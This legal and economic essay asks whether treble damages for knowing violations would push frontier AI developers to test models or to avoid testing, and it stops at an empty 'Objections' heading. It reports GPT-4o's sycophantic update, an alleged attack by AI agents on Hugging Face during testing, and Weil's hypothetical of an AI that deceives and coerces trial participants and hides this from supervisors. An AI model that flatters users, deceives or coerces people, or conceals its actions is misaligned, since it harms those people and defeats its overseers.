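# Treble Damages for Knowing Violations and Safety Investment by Frontier AI Developers

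## Damages that multiply when a violation is knowing

Treble damages are three times the loss that a plaintiff proves in a civil lawsuit. Several federal and state statutes provide for them, and some allow the extra money only when the defendant broke the law willfully or knowingly. These rules cover matters such as patent infringement, unwanted telephone calls, fraud on the government and unfair dealing with consumers. A similar rule for artificial intelligence would apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

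Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model gives dangerous advice about medicines. The company releases the model anyway, and some users follow the advice and are harmed. Fairness alone might settle whether the company should owe those users three times their loss. It is harder to say whether the threat of treble damages would improve the company's conduct before release, because a company can avoid a penalty for knowing violations either by fixing the hazards it finds or by not testing for them.

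### Kinds of damages

Compensatory damages are meant only to cover the victim's loss. If a faulty model costs a small business $1 million, compensatory damages are $1 million and treble damages are $3 million, including the compensation. Many statutes set triple damages as a maximum, so a court can award double damages or add nothing to the compensation.

Punitive damages, like multiplied damages, go beyond compensation. A judge or jury sets them case by case to punish and deter, usually only after proof of malice or recklessness. The two categories overlap, since the Supreme Court has long described multiplied patent damages as punitive. But a statutory multiple has a known limit, so a company's lawyers can put the worst case at three times the expected loss. A punitive award depends much more on how a particular jury reacts to the facts.

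Statutory damages are a sum per violation that the legislature fixes in advance, and the plaintiff does not have to prove actual loss. They suit wrongs that do each victim little harm, such as an unwanted call, or whose harm is hard to measure, such as copying a photograph.

### From negligence to actual knowledge

Most multipliers depend on the defendant's state of mind, and lawyers rank states of mind by blame. Strict liability falls below the ranking because it requires no proof of fault. Negligence ranks lowest and is the failure to take reasonable care, whether or not the defendant knew of the risk. The U.S. Supreme Court defined the states above negligence in *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011). A reckless defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead. A willfully blind defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning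 it. Actual knowledge ranks highest.

In *Global-Tech*, a company called Pentalpha copied a rival's deep fryer from a model sold overseas, which carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patent, without mentioning that it was a copy. The Court held that willful blindness counts as knowledge and that a jury could find it on those facts. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy.

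Recklessness has a looser meaning in some civil cases. In *Safeco*, a 2007 decision on credit reporting, the Supreme Court treated a person as reckless if he merely has reason to know the facts that make his conduct unreasonably risky. Under that reading, a developer could be reckless about an obvious hazard that nobody at the company had noticed.

The developer in the medicines example could be at any of these levels of culpability. It is negligent if it never thought to test medical answers but a careful company would have. It is reckless if early users' complaints were frequent enough to show a serious risk and it released the model without investigating. It is willfully blind if its engineers felt nearly sure of the fault and a manager cancelled the test to keep the result out of its files. If it has the failed test result, it has actual knowledge. The lowest level that triggers a statute's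 multiplier therefore determines how much a developer can save by not testing.

### The statutes compared

Patent law is the oldest example. The Patent Act of 1793 required treble damages in every successful infringement suit. In 1836 Congress left the increase to the court's discretion, and the Supreme Court later attributed the change to the injustice of treating an infringer who acted in ignorance or good faith like a "wanton and malicious pirate". The text of the current provision, 35 U.S.C. § 284, allows a court to raise damages up to three times without requiring willfulness, but judges added that requirement. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Halo Electronics, Inc. v. Pulse Electronics, Inc.* (2016), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts should generally reserve the increase for egregious cases typified by willful misconduct, and that even then they need not grant it. In a companion case,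 a jury awarded the medical device maker Stryker $70 million in lost profits, and the trial judge added $6.1 million and trebled the total to more than $228 million. The appeals court threw out the trebling, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration under its more flexible standard.

Copyright law sets a range for damages instead of multiplying them. Under § 504 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code (2024), an owner can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. An infringer who proves that it had no reason to suspect infringement may owe as little as $200. The statute assigns these decisions to "the court", but in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television, Inc.* (1998) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitles the parties to have a jury set the amount.

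The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated and prerecorded calls, lets plaintiffs recover their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. According to the law firm Burr & Forman, a court may raise each $500 to $1,500 for a willful and knowing violation, though courts disagree about what those words require. Manatt's *One Call, One Damage Award, Holds Texas Federal Court* describes a magistrate judge who thought it was enough that the caller should have known, a standard close to negligence. He still refused to triple the damages because the evidence showed only carelessness.

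The Defend Trade Secrets Act has a much higher threshold. It allows exemplary damages of up to twice the compensation, on top of the compensation itself, for a theft that is both willful and malicious. Congress did not define "willful and malicious", and courts take its meaning from state law, as the National Law Review notes.

The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the federal government, imposes liability only for knowing violations. Section 3729 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor gains little by avoiding the facts. Every liable defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a civil penalty. A court may reduce the damages to double the loss if the defendant discloses everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates, and does so before any prosecution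 or known investigation has begun.

Two state consumer laws also multiply damages for knowing violations. Section 17.50 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, *Relief for Consumers*, sets separate tiers of damages for knowing and intentional conduct. Section 9 of Massachusetts chapter 93A, *Civil actions and remedies*, requires at least double damages if a court finds a willful or knowing violation. It applies the same multiple to a defendant that refuses a settlement in bad faith, so a company's conduct after the harm can also increase what it owes.

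All of these contrast with section 4 of the Clayton Act, the general provision for private antitrust suits. Under 15 U.S.C. § 15, *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation "shall recover threefold the damages". Trebling requires no further proof of the defendant's state of mind.

| Statute | Trigger for the higher sum | Amount | Who decides |
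|---|---|---|---|
| Patent Act, § 284 | None in the text; courts generally require egregious, typically willful, infringement | Up to 3 times damages | Juries found willfulness in *Halo* and *Stryker*; the judge decides on any increase |
| Copyright Act, § 504(c) | Willful infringement | Ceiling per work rises from $30,000 to $150,000 | Jury, or judge if nobody asks for a jury |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act, § 227(b)(3) | Willful or knowing violation | Up to 3 times actual loss or $500 per violation | Court, at its discretion |
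| Defend Trade Secrets Act, § 1836(b)(3) | Willful and malicious theft | Compensation plus up to 2 times more | Court |
| False Claims Act, § 3729 | Knowing violation, including deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard | 3 times the government's loss plus a penalty; at least 2 times after prompt disclosure | Trebling follows from liability; the court may reduce it |
| Texas consumer law, § 17.50 | Knowing or intentional conduct | Up to 3 times economic damages; if intentional, up to 3 times mental anguish damages too | Trier of fact (jury, or judge sitting alone) |
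| Massachusetts chapter 93A, § 9 | Willful or knowing violation, or bad-faith refusal to settle | 2 to 3 times damages | Court |
| Clayton Act, § 4 | Any antitrust violation that injures business or property | 3 times damages | Automatic |

The Clayton Act multiplies damages automatically, so a defendant gains nothing by having known less. The other entries in the table multiply damages, in law or in practice, only when the violation was knowing, so a defendant who did not know pays less for the same harm. The False Claims Act narrows that advantage by defining knowledge to include recklessness.

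### Which of these could reach an AI system

Most of the statutes protect interests unrelated to those of a user who follows bad advice. Copyright law can reach a deployed model that reproduces someone's work, and patent and trade secret law can reach a developer that takes another firm's technology, but none of them compensates an injured person. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, as Greenberg Traurig expl​ain in *Understanding the Telephone Consumer Protection Act*, so a business that uses a voice model to call strangers takes an obvious risk. That business would usually be the defendant, and the developer would often be involved only indirectly. A developer that sold a model to a federal agency and lied about its test results could face the False Claims Act, though only for the government's own losses. The Clayton Act applies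 only to antitrust violations.

Consumer law comes closer, since a Texan who lost savings because a company knowingly misdescribed what its chatbot could do might claim treble economic damages. The family of a user who died generally could not, because section 17.49(e) of the Texas Statutes (2025) excludes claims for bodily injury and death from the consumer law, with narrow exceptions. The main exception is for claimants whom another statute allows to sue under that law.

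Massachusetts has no such exclusion. In *Responding to Chapter 93A demand letters in product liability cases*, Polglase and Polansky (2013) warned manufacturers that a product liability suit in the state will almost always include a chapter 93A claim, because the state's highest court held in *Maillet v. ATF-Davidson Co.* (1990) that a breach of warranty generally violates chapter 93A. Warranty claims do not depend on what the maker knew. Under the state's jury instructions, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant supplied the product, that the plaintiff used it in a foreseeable way, that a defect made it unreasonably dangerous when it left the defendant's hands, that the danger caused the injury, and how great the injury was. A maker that did not know of the defect pays for the loss, while one that acted willfully or knowingly pays at least double. The multiple applies to the whole judgment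 on all claims arising from the same events.

This is the existing rule closest to one that an AI statute might adopt, which would impose liability for the injury without fault and multiply the damages if the violation was knowing. It applies in one state, and it helps a person injured by an AI model only if the court accepts that the model is a product with a warranty or finds some other unfair or deceptive practice.

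The Texas and Massachusetts multiples described above are for private plaintiffs, and public enforcement is separate. Eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California's suit of November 2026 seeks civil penalties and court orders. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, from which AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Because the alleged harm arose during testing, a multiplier limited to deployed systems would not cover it.

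For most physical injuries, a victim must rely on ordinary tort law, the judge-made rules on civil wrongs. A victim can recover compensation for negligence if the developer failed to take reasonable care, which can include failing to test. Where strict liability for defective products applies, the victim does not have to prove any such failure. Punitive damages may also be available for malice or recklessness, though not everywhere. In *Elliston v. Wing Enterprises, Inc.*, a federal court threw out a demand for punitive damages on claims of negligent design and failure to warn, because Massachusetts allows them only where a statute does. Tort law therefore already has a penalty that depends on state of mind. A multiplier triggered by knowledge would have a lower threshold, since a company can know of a defect without malice, and the company could work out the multiplier beforehand.

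### Testing and mitigation

Safety investment before release consists of testing and mitigation, and treble damages for knowing violations can encourage mitigation while discouraging testing. Testing is spending to find out whether a model is hazardous, for instance on automated evaluations or trials with outside experts. Mitigation is spending or delay to reduce a hazard, for instance by retraining the model, adding filters, or postponing the launch. A developer that finds a fault and repairs it avoids the harm and the damages. If it finds the fault and releases the model anyway, it may owe three times the loss. If it never tests, and a court treats the omission as mere negligence, it owes only the loss itself.

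Testing also leaves records, which US plaintiffs can obtain in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In *Wicked-Lite Supply v. Woodforest Lighting*, a dispute between two businesses, the seller of failing lights insisted that nothing was wrong and sent replacements it knew were incompatible. Discovery showed that it had known of the faults. The seller had to pay triple damages, according to *Massachusetts Appeals Court Affirms Treble Damages for Knowing Chapter 93A Violation* (National Law Review, 2025).

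An episode at OpenAI shows how the two kinds of investment differ in practice. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later wrote that its automated evaluations had looked good and that a small trial group of users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

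Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticized OpenAI's testing, taking the missing evaluation as one sign of a premature release. The programmer Willison (2025) instead faulted mitigation. He thought the company's biggest mistake was putting the favorable numbers ahead of the testers' impressions, since those impressions were a warning and it could have waited. Both readings fit OpenAI's account. The testers' unease falls well short of knowledge, so a plaintiff seeking multiplied damages would probably have had to argue recklessness, citing those earlier discussions. A failed sycophancy evaluation would have made the plaintiff's case much easier. Under a knowledge-triggered multiplier, OpenAI would therefore have had a strong reason to hold the update back after failing such an evaluation, but also a reason not to build one that it might fail.

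## What economic theory predicts about testing and mitigation

In economic theory, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will keep spending on safety until another dollar of precaution would save it less than a dollar in damages. If every victim sued and won, compensatory damages alone would give companies the right incentive, and multiplying them would make companies too cautious. The economic argument for a multiplier starts from the fact that many victims never collect damages.

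### The multiplier that restores deterrence

An example in Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) shows why compensation is enough to induce the best level of care when injurers always pay. An accident would cause a loss of 100. With no care its probability is 15%, so the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Moderate care is best for society because the cost of care plus the expected loss is 13, compared with 15 for no care and 14 for high care. An injurer that pays for every accident faces the same totals, so it chooses moderate care.

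Now suppose the injurer pays for only one accident in three, because some victims never learn what hurt them and others cannot prove it. The table extends the example to this situation and to treble damages. Each figure is the injurer's cost of care plus expected damages.

| Level of care | Pays every time | Pays one time in three | Pays one time in three, damages trebled | Pays every time, damages trebled |
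|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | **5** | 15 | 45 |
| Moderate | **13** | 6.3 | **13** | 33 |
| High | 14 | 8.7 | 14 | **30** |

The bold figure in each column marks the injurer's cheapest choice. An injurer that pays damages one time in three does best by taking no care. Trebling brings its costs back to the original figures, so it chooses moderate care again. But if the injurer already pays every time, trebling leads it to choose high care, spending an extra 3 to prevent an expected loss of 2.

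If a wrongdoer causes harm H and pays for it with probability p, its expected damages are p × H. Raising damages to H/p brings the expected payment back to H, so the right multiplier is 1/p. This is 3 for a developer that pays one time in three and 2.5 for one that pays 40% of the time. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds an early version of this rule in Beccaria's 1766 work on crimes and punishments, and credits its modern prominence to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker.

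Craswell also shows that the rule assumes a firm's chance of paying for harm does not depend on how careful it is, which is often false. In his example, a firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak and can change its operations so that a leak would do $5 million of damage instead of $6 million. The change is worth $10,000 to society. If the firm has a 25% chance of paying for a leak either way, the change saves it only $2,500 in expected damages, and multiplying damages by four restores the full $10,000. But if the safer operation also cuts that chance to 10%, expected damages fall from $15,000 to $5,000, and the firm saves the full $10,000 without a multiplier. Craswell thinks most legal regimes resemble this second case, because serious violations are more likely to be punished than marginal ones. He concludes that a single multiplier for all defendants should usually be lower than 1/p. If careful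 AI developers are much less likely to lose in court than careless ones, a flat multiple of three could be too high even where victims collect only a third of the time.

Neither version of the rule depends on what the defendant knew. Two developers that cause the same harm, with the same chance of escaping payment, should owe the same multiple even if one has a failed test in its files and the other never ran the test. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) conclude that, to deter properly, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They acknowledge that this conflicts with current law, which emphasizes how reprehensible the conduct was. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) likewise argues that compensation alone deters too little in the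 case of AI, and that requiring malice or recklessness for any further damages fits poorly with the aim of correcting this.

### Arguments for a knowledge trigger

The oldest reason for asking what the defendant knew is blame. Karshtedt, in *Enhancing Patent Damages*, traces patent law's requirement of actual knowledge to pre-industrial lawsuits over assault, libel and seduction, in which courts punished people for deliberately wronging others. Many people would still say that a company that knowingly releases a dangerous product deserves a harsher penalty than one that made a mistake. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on its shareholders and customers and leave the culpable employees no worse off. Apart from the risk that defendants escape liability, they accept one deterrence argument for damages above compensation, which is that such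 damages may be needed to take away illicit gains from malicious acts. That argument applies to a person who enjoys hurting someone, but it is a poor fit for a developer that releases a useful product with a known fault, because most of the developer's gain comes from customers who wanted the product.

A knowledge trigger also limits overdeterrence, the excessive caution in the last column of the table. Craswell explains that a very large penalty does no harm if defendants can be certain of avoiding it by meeting a clear standard, since they will meet it. Developers could be certain of complying with a rule against lying about test results, but not with a rule against releasing an AI model with a known hazard. They release every large model with some known hazards, and Weil himself writes that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A developer that tests thoroughly will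 therefore have a list of remaining hazards on the day of release, and it matters a great deal whether the multiplier applies to them.

The argument from concealment is the closest to the economists' own reasoning. A company that knows of a hazard can hide it, as the lighting seller in *Wicked-Lite* tried to do, and if it succeeds, its chance of paying damages falls. If that chance falls from 40% to 20%, the right multiplier rises from 2.5 to 5. Knowledge of the hazard may therefore be a rough sign that the defendant was likely to escape liability.

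But knowing about a risk can also make liability harder to escape, because the knowledge leaves documents. A victim who sues a developer that never tested may have no evidence that the AI model was at fault or that anyone could have foreseen the problem. The developer that did not test is then more likely to avoid paying, and the 1/p rule would give it the larger multiplier. The concealment argument therefore supports higher damages for hiding evidence more clearly than for having it.

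### Liability and the incentive to learn about risk

The accident example assumes that the injurer knows its own risks. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) drops that assumption and examines when liability would lead injurers to learn their risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014) summarizes and extends his results. In their version, an activity may be dangerous or fairly safe, and the injurer does not at first know which. An uninformed injurer must choose one level of care to suit the average danger, which is too little if the activity is dangerous and too much if it is safe. An informed injurer can match its care to the danger, so information lowers the combined cost of care and accidents.

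Shavell found that strict liability leads injurers to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. The injurer bears the whole cost of accidents and care, so it receives the whole benefit of learning more.

The effects of a negligence rule are less predictable. In another 1992 article, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that it leads injurers to gather *too much* information, since an injurer that learns the required standard and meets it no longer pays for the accidents that still happen. In his own article, Shavell considered several forms of the rule, some basing liability only on the care taken and others also on whether the injurer had tried to find out about the risk. He concluded that the incentive to learn depends on the form of the rule.

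A court would have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, and Shavell's 2002 work explains why that is hard. The court must reconstruct how likely an investigation was to succeed when the company could have started it, what success would have been worth, and what the work would have cost. A company unsure of the court's view may do more research than is worthwhile, while one that expects the court never to learn of the opportunity may do none. Shavell's example is a drug maker that could have developed a substitute without a side effect. He adds that companies have a further reason not to begin research, because beginning it can create the evidence that an opportunity existed. A court would face the same difficulty in deciding whether a careful company would have built the sycophancy evaluation that OpenAI lacked in early 2025. Weil expects negligence law to enforce only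 well-established safety practices, and favors strict liability because it also rewards developers for finding new ones.

Even under strict liability, insurance can discourage a company from learning how much risk it poses. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this can still happen when the information is free. A company that doesn't know its risk can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. Once it knows, it will pay a low premium if it is safe or a high one if it is dangerous, and a risk-averse company may not want to take that gamble. As a partial remedy, Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that insurers usually renew policies every year and charge more after bad losses, so the insured company still has some reason to be careful.

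Shavell's favorable result for strict liability also requires that an injurer pay the same amount for a given harm whether or not it knew of the danger. Treble damages for knowing violations do not meet this condition, because they are designed to make an injurer pay more if it knew.

### A model of the developer's choice

A small economic model shows how this affects testing and mitigation. It uses the earlier example of a developer that is about to release an AI model and does not know whether the AI gives dangerous advice about medicines. The symbols are as follows.

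- **h** is the probability that the hazard exists.
- **H** is the expected harm to users if it exists and the developer leaves it alone.
- **t** is the cost of testing, which always reveals the hazard if there is one.
- **c** is the cost of mitigation.
- **p** is the probability that the developer has to pay damages for the harm.
- **m** is the multiplier.
- **q** is the probability that a court which awards damages also applies the multiplier, if the developer had tested and found the hazard. **q0** is the same probability if it had never tested.

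A developer that releases the AI model with a known hazard expects to pay

pH(1 + (m − 1)q).

The 1 in the brackets is ordinary compensation. The rest is the extra damages, which the developer owes with probability q if it tested and q0 if it never did. Under a knowledge trigger, q is larger than q0, and this difference rewards developers for not testing.

The developer always pays for testing but pays for mitigation only if the test finds a hazard. If mitigation removes the whole hazard, testing and mitigating costs t + hc on average. Not testing costs an average of h × pH(1 + (m − 1)q0).

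This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. The hazard exists with probability 0.2 and, if it exists, causes expected harm of 1,000. The developer pays damages 40% of the time, and testing costs 10. Courts apply treble damages half the time when the developer knew of the hazard (q = 0.5) and never when it did not test (q0 = 0).

Suppose mitigation costs 500 and removes the hazard completely. Without a multiplier, a developer that already knows of the hazard expects to pay 400 in damages and will not spend 500 to avoid them. With the multiplier, it expects to pay 800, so it makes the fix, as the multiplier's supporters hope.

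Before testing, however, the developer does not know whether there is a problem to fix. If it does not test, it expects to pay 0.2 × 400, or 80. If it tests and fixes what it finds, it expects to pay 10 + 0.2 × 500, or 110. It therefore does not test, and users bear the same expected harm of 200 as they would without the multiplier. Testing would be much better for society, since spending an expected 110 on testing and fixing would prevent expected harm of 200.

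Now suppose that mitigation costs only 120 but halves the harm, as a filter might if it caught half of the dangerous answers. Without a multiplier, a developer that finds the hazard would spend 120 on mitigation and expect to pay 200 in damages for the remaining harm. The total of 320 is less than the 400 it would expect to pay without mitigating. The expected cost of testing and mitigating is therefore 10 + 0.2 × 320 = 74, compared with 80 for not testing, so the developer tests.

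Then the legislature adds the multiplier, and courts apply it to the remaining harm because the developer knew the filter was incomplete. Expected damages for that harm double from 200 to 400. Testing and mitigating now costs 10 + 0.2 × 520, or 114. Not testing still costs 80, so the developer stops testing, and expected harm to users rises from 100 to 200.

| Developer's choice | Its cost without a multiplier | Its cost with the multiplier | Expected harm to users |
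|---|---|---|---|
| **Expensive full fix (500)** | | | |
| Do not test | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| Test, then release unchanged | 90 | 170 | 200 |
| Test and fix | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| **Cheap partial fix (120)** | | | |
| Do not test | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| Test, then release unchanged | 90 | 170 | 200 |
| Test and halve the harm | 74 | 114 | 100 |

The developer could also mitigate without testing. With these figures, that would cost 500 for the full fix and 160 for the partial one, so it is never the best choice.

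### What the result depends on

Much of this does not depend on the invented figures. When q0 is zero, the multiplier does not change the cost of not testing, and it can raise but never lower the cost of dealing with a known hazard. It therefore cannot strengthen a developer's incentive to test before release, and it weakens that incentive if some known harm would remain after mitigation.

With the figures above, the multiplier changes what a developer does about a known hazard only if a full fix costs between 400 and 800. A cheaper fix is already worthwhile under ordinary compensation, and a more expensive one is not worthwhile even with the multiplier. But whenever the fix costs more than 400, a developer concerned only with liability is better off not finding the hazard, because not knowing limits its expected damages to 400. Such a developer would therefore avoid looking for the hazards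 that the multiplier would lead it to fix.

Making tests cheaper, through subsidies or better tools, would not help, because the main expense is what the developer must do or pay after a bad result. Even if testing were free, testing and fixing would cost 100 in the first case, and testing and mitigating would cost 104 in the second, both still more than 80.

The most important number in the model is therefore q0, the chance that a court multiplies damages against a developer that never tested. For the expensive fix, not testing costs 80 × (1 + 2q0), which exceeds 110 once q0 is above about 0.19. For the partial fix, the threshold is about 0.21. With these figures, it would be enough for courts to multiply damages in somewhat more than one in five of the cases that untested developers lose, so they would not have to treat ignorance as harshly as knowledge. Whether they would do so depends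 on how readily they find recklessness or willful blindness when a company has no test results, which is a question of legal doctrine.

The value of q matters nearly as much for the partial fix. The calculation assumed that a developer which halves a known hazard is as likely to face the multiplier as one that ignores it. A court might well be more lenient with a developer that made a serious effort. If the court never multiplied damages for the remaining harm, testing and mitigating would cost 74 again and the developer would test. But the developer would stop testing once the chance of a multiplier on the remaining harm exceeded 7.5%.

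Another assumption is that testing does not affect the chance of paying ordinary damages. It might, given Shavell's point that research can create evidence. In the partial-fix case, even without a multiplier, the developer does better by not testing if the test records raise victims' chance of winning from 40% to anything above 46%. Some of the reluctance to test therefore comes from legal discovery and would exist under purely compensatory damages, though a multiplier adds to it.

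The tests in the model are also perfect, unlike real ones. A developer that runs a weak test and passes can truthfully say that it looked and found nothing. That may protect it from a finding of knowledge better than running no test, with little risk of finding a problem. Developers would then have an incentive to run tests that seldom find anything, which is harder for a court to recognize than a failure to test at all.

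### When the multiplier helps

The prediction is much more favorable to the multiplier if the developer has other reasons to test. Companies test AI models to make them work, to satisfy business customers and to avoid embarrassment. Suppose these benefits are worth b to the developer. If a full fix is expensive, a developer facing the multiplier tests and fixes whenever b is more than 30, the difference between 110 and 80. Without the multiplier, the same developer would test, find the hazard and release the AI model anyway, so the multiplier reduces expected harm from 200 to zero. If only the partial fix is available, the multiplier is harmful whenever b is less than 34. Above 34, the developer tests and mitigates with or without it.

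For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, $30 million is not a large commercial benefit from testing something its customers care about. The benefit is probably smallest for hazards that customers do not notice or that fall on other people. Shavell observes that commercial buyers often judge risk fairly well because they buy repeatedly and in quantity, while ordinary consumers know little about complicated products. By that reasoning, a developer would keep testing whether its AI model makes errors in a bank's accounts even with a damages multiplier. It would have less commercial reason to test for rare harms to isolated users, or for help the model might give someone planning to hurt a third party.

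In the model, the multiplier never deters testing that would lead to a complete fix, because no harm remains for it to multiply. Some software faults can be fixed completely. Others, such as a tendency to flatter users or to give bad medical advice in unusual conversations, are likely to become rarer without disappearing, so the partial-fix case describes them better.

A third possibility, which the model has so far excluded, is that a developer that does not test learns of the hazard after release, through user complaints or journalists' investigations. Suppose that the hazard in the case of the expensive fix becomes known after it has caused 250 of its expected 1,000 in harm. The developer now faces 600 in expected damages for the remaining 750, because the multiplier applies to harm it knows about, so it pays 500 for the fix. Before release, the expected cost of not testing is therefore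 0.2 × (100 + 500), or 120. Testing and fixing costs 110, so the developer tests. It would not have tested under compensatory damages alone, but with the multiplier, ignorance only postpones the cost of the fix.

This works only if the hazard emerges neither too early nor too late. If it emerged almost at once, the developer could wait and fix it then, and if it emerged very late, most of the harm would already have occurred at single damages. The partial fix does not produce the same benefit at 250, because not testing would cost 104 and testing would cost 114. Still, the example suggests that a knowledge-triggered multiplier is most useful against hazards that users will discover within a moderate time and that the developer can then remove. Its effect is worst for hazards that stay hidden or can't be traced to the AI model, and that are also expensive to reduce and impossible to eliminate.

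All these figures assume that the developer can pay whatever a court awards and that no rival gains by releasing first.

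## Why the largest harms weaken the threat of multiplied damages

A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once they would bankrupt it. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof when it could not fully compensate its victims. Many small firms are judgment-proof against one serious accident, and even the richest company is against a large enough catastrophe. Treble damages would exhaust a company's money at a third of the harm it would take with ordinary damages.

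### When a company cannot pay

Suppose a developer could raise $30 billion from its assets, insurers and investors. The table shows what it would pay, in billions of dollars, for accidents of different sizes if victims always sued and won.

| Harm | Paid under single damages | Paid under treble damages | Added by trebling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
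| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 300 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

For a developer that can pay at most $30 billion, trebling has its full effect on harms up to $10 billion, a shrinking effect above that, and none from $30 billion upward. Between those two figures, it also removes the financial reason to limit the damage. Reducing a $20 billion harm to $15 billion would save the developer $5 billion under single damages but nothing under treble damages, because it would pay $30 billion either way. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes the general point that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm becomes.

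This matters most if rare catastrophes account for most of the expected harm. Imagine that a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million from the smaller accident and $1 billion from the larger. The same developer expects to pay $130 million under single damages and $330 million under treble damages, and the whole increase comes from the smaller accident. If the developer halved the chance of the trillion-dollar catastrophe, its expected payment would fall by $15 million under either rule, while expected harm would fall by $500 million.

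The harm thresholds in AI legislation are far below these amounts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for example, defines catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 billion in under six days and $3 billion, the trebled amount, in about sixteen. Revenue overstates what it could pay, because it also had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. But a company of that size could probably still pay $3 billion, so the threat of treble damages would still be effective at the California threshold.

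Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers would cover. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could and that Anthropic and the smaller startups probably could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI. His answer for Anthropic may be out of date, because he put its revenue at about $2 billion a year and it now earns more than that every two weeks. But no developer could pay for the worst cases. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use an AI system to deploy a more destructive virus.

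### Weil's proposal

Weil's solution is to charge developers for catastrophic risks through lawsuits over smaller accidents. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, at a loss of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The developers were lucky, because a system that deceives people might have done something much worse.

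Suppose the jury finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe too large to insure, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would have the defendants pay that amount as punitive damages, $20 million to each participant, on top of compensation, so that they pay for the catastrophic risk while they still have the money.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

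S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- **N** is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes that the defendant's conduct created.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and **CT** is the total harm for which the defendant could expect to pay compensation.
- **EP** measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the injury halves that risk, and 0.2 if halving the injury cuts it by only 10%. **EA** is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

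A trial participant whom the system deceived would therefore receive a larger share than a supplier whose invoice the system got wrong, because preventing deception does more to prevent a catastrophe.

Weil would award these damages without proof of malice or recklessness, even where liability is strict. The makers of the clinical trial system presumably believed it was safe, since they deployed it. They still exposed the public to the risk, but a rule that required recklessness would usually exempt them from these damages. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, he points out that compensation can deter too little because a risk is uninsurable or because few victims sue, and that neither reason depends on the defendant's attitude.

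The developer's knowledge would still affect the size of the award. Weil defines N as the estimate that a reasonable person would have made with the information that the defendant had or should have had. This definition gives developers much less reason to avoid testing than a knowledge-triggered multiplier does. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a model has a flaw, and that the flaw would create a catastrophic risk valued at $2 billion. Before testing, a reasonable estimate of the risk is $400 million. A test would raise the estimate to $2 billion one time in five and lower it to zero otherwise, so the average would stay at $400 million. If developers paid the estimated value of the risks they ran, testing would not raise the amount they expected to pay, and they could save money by repairing any flaw it revealed or holding the model back. A knowledge-triggered multiplier adds damages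 after a bad test result, with no matching reduction after a good one.

### Objections to the proposal

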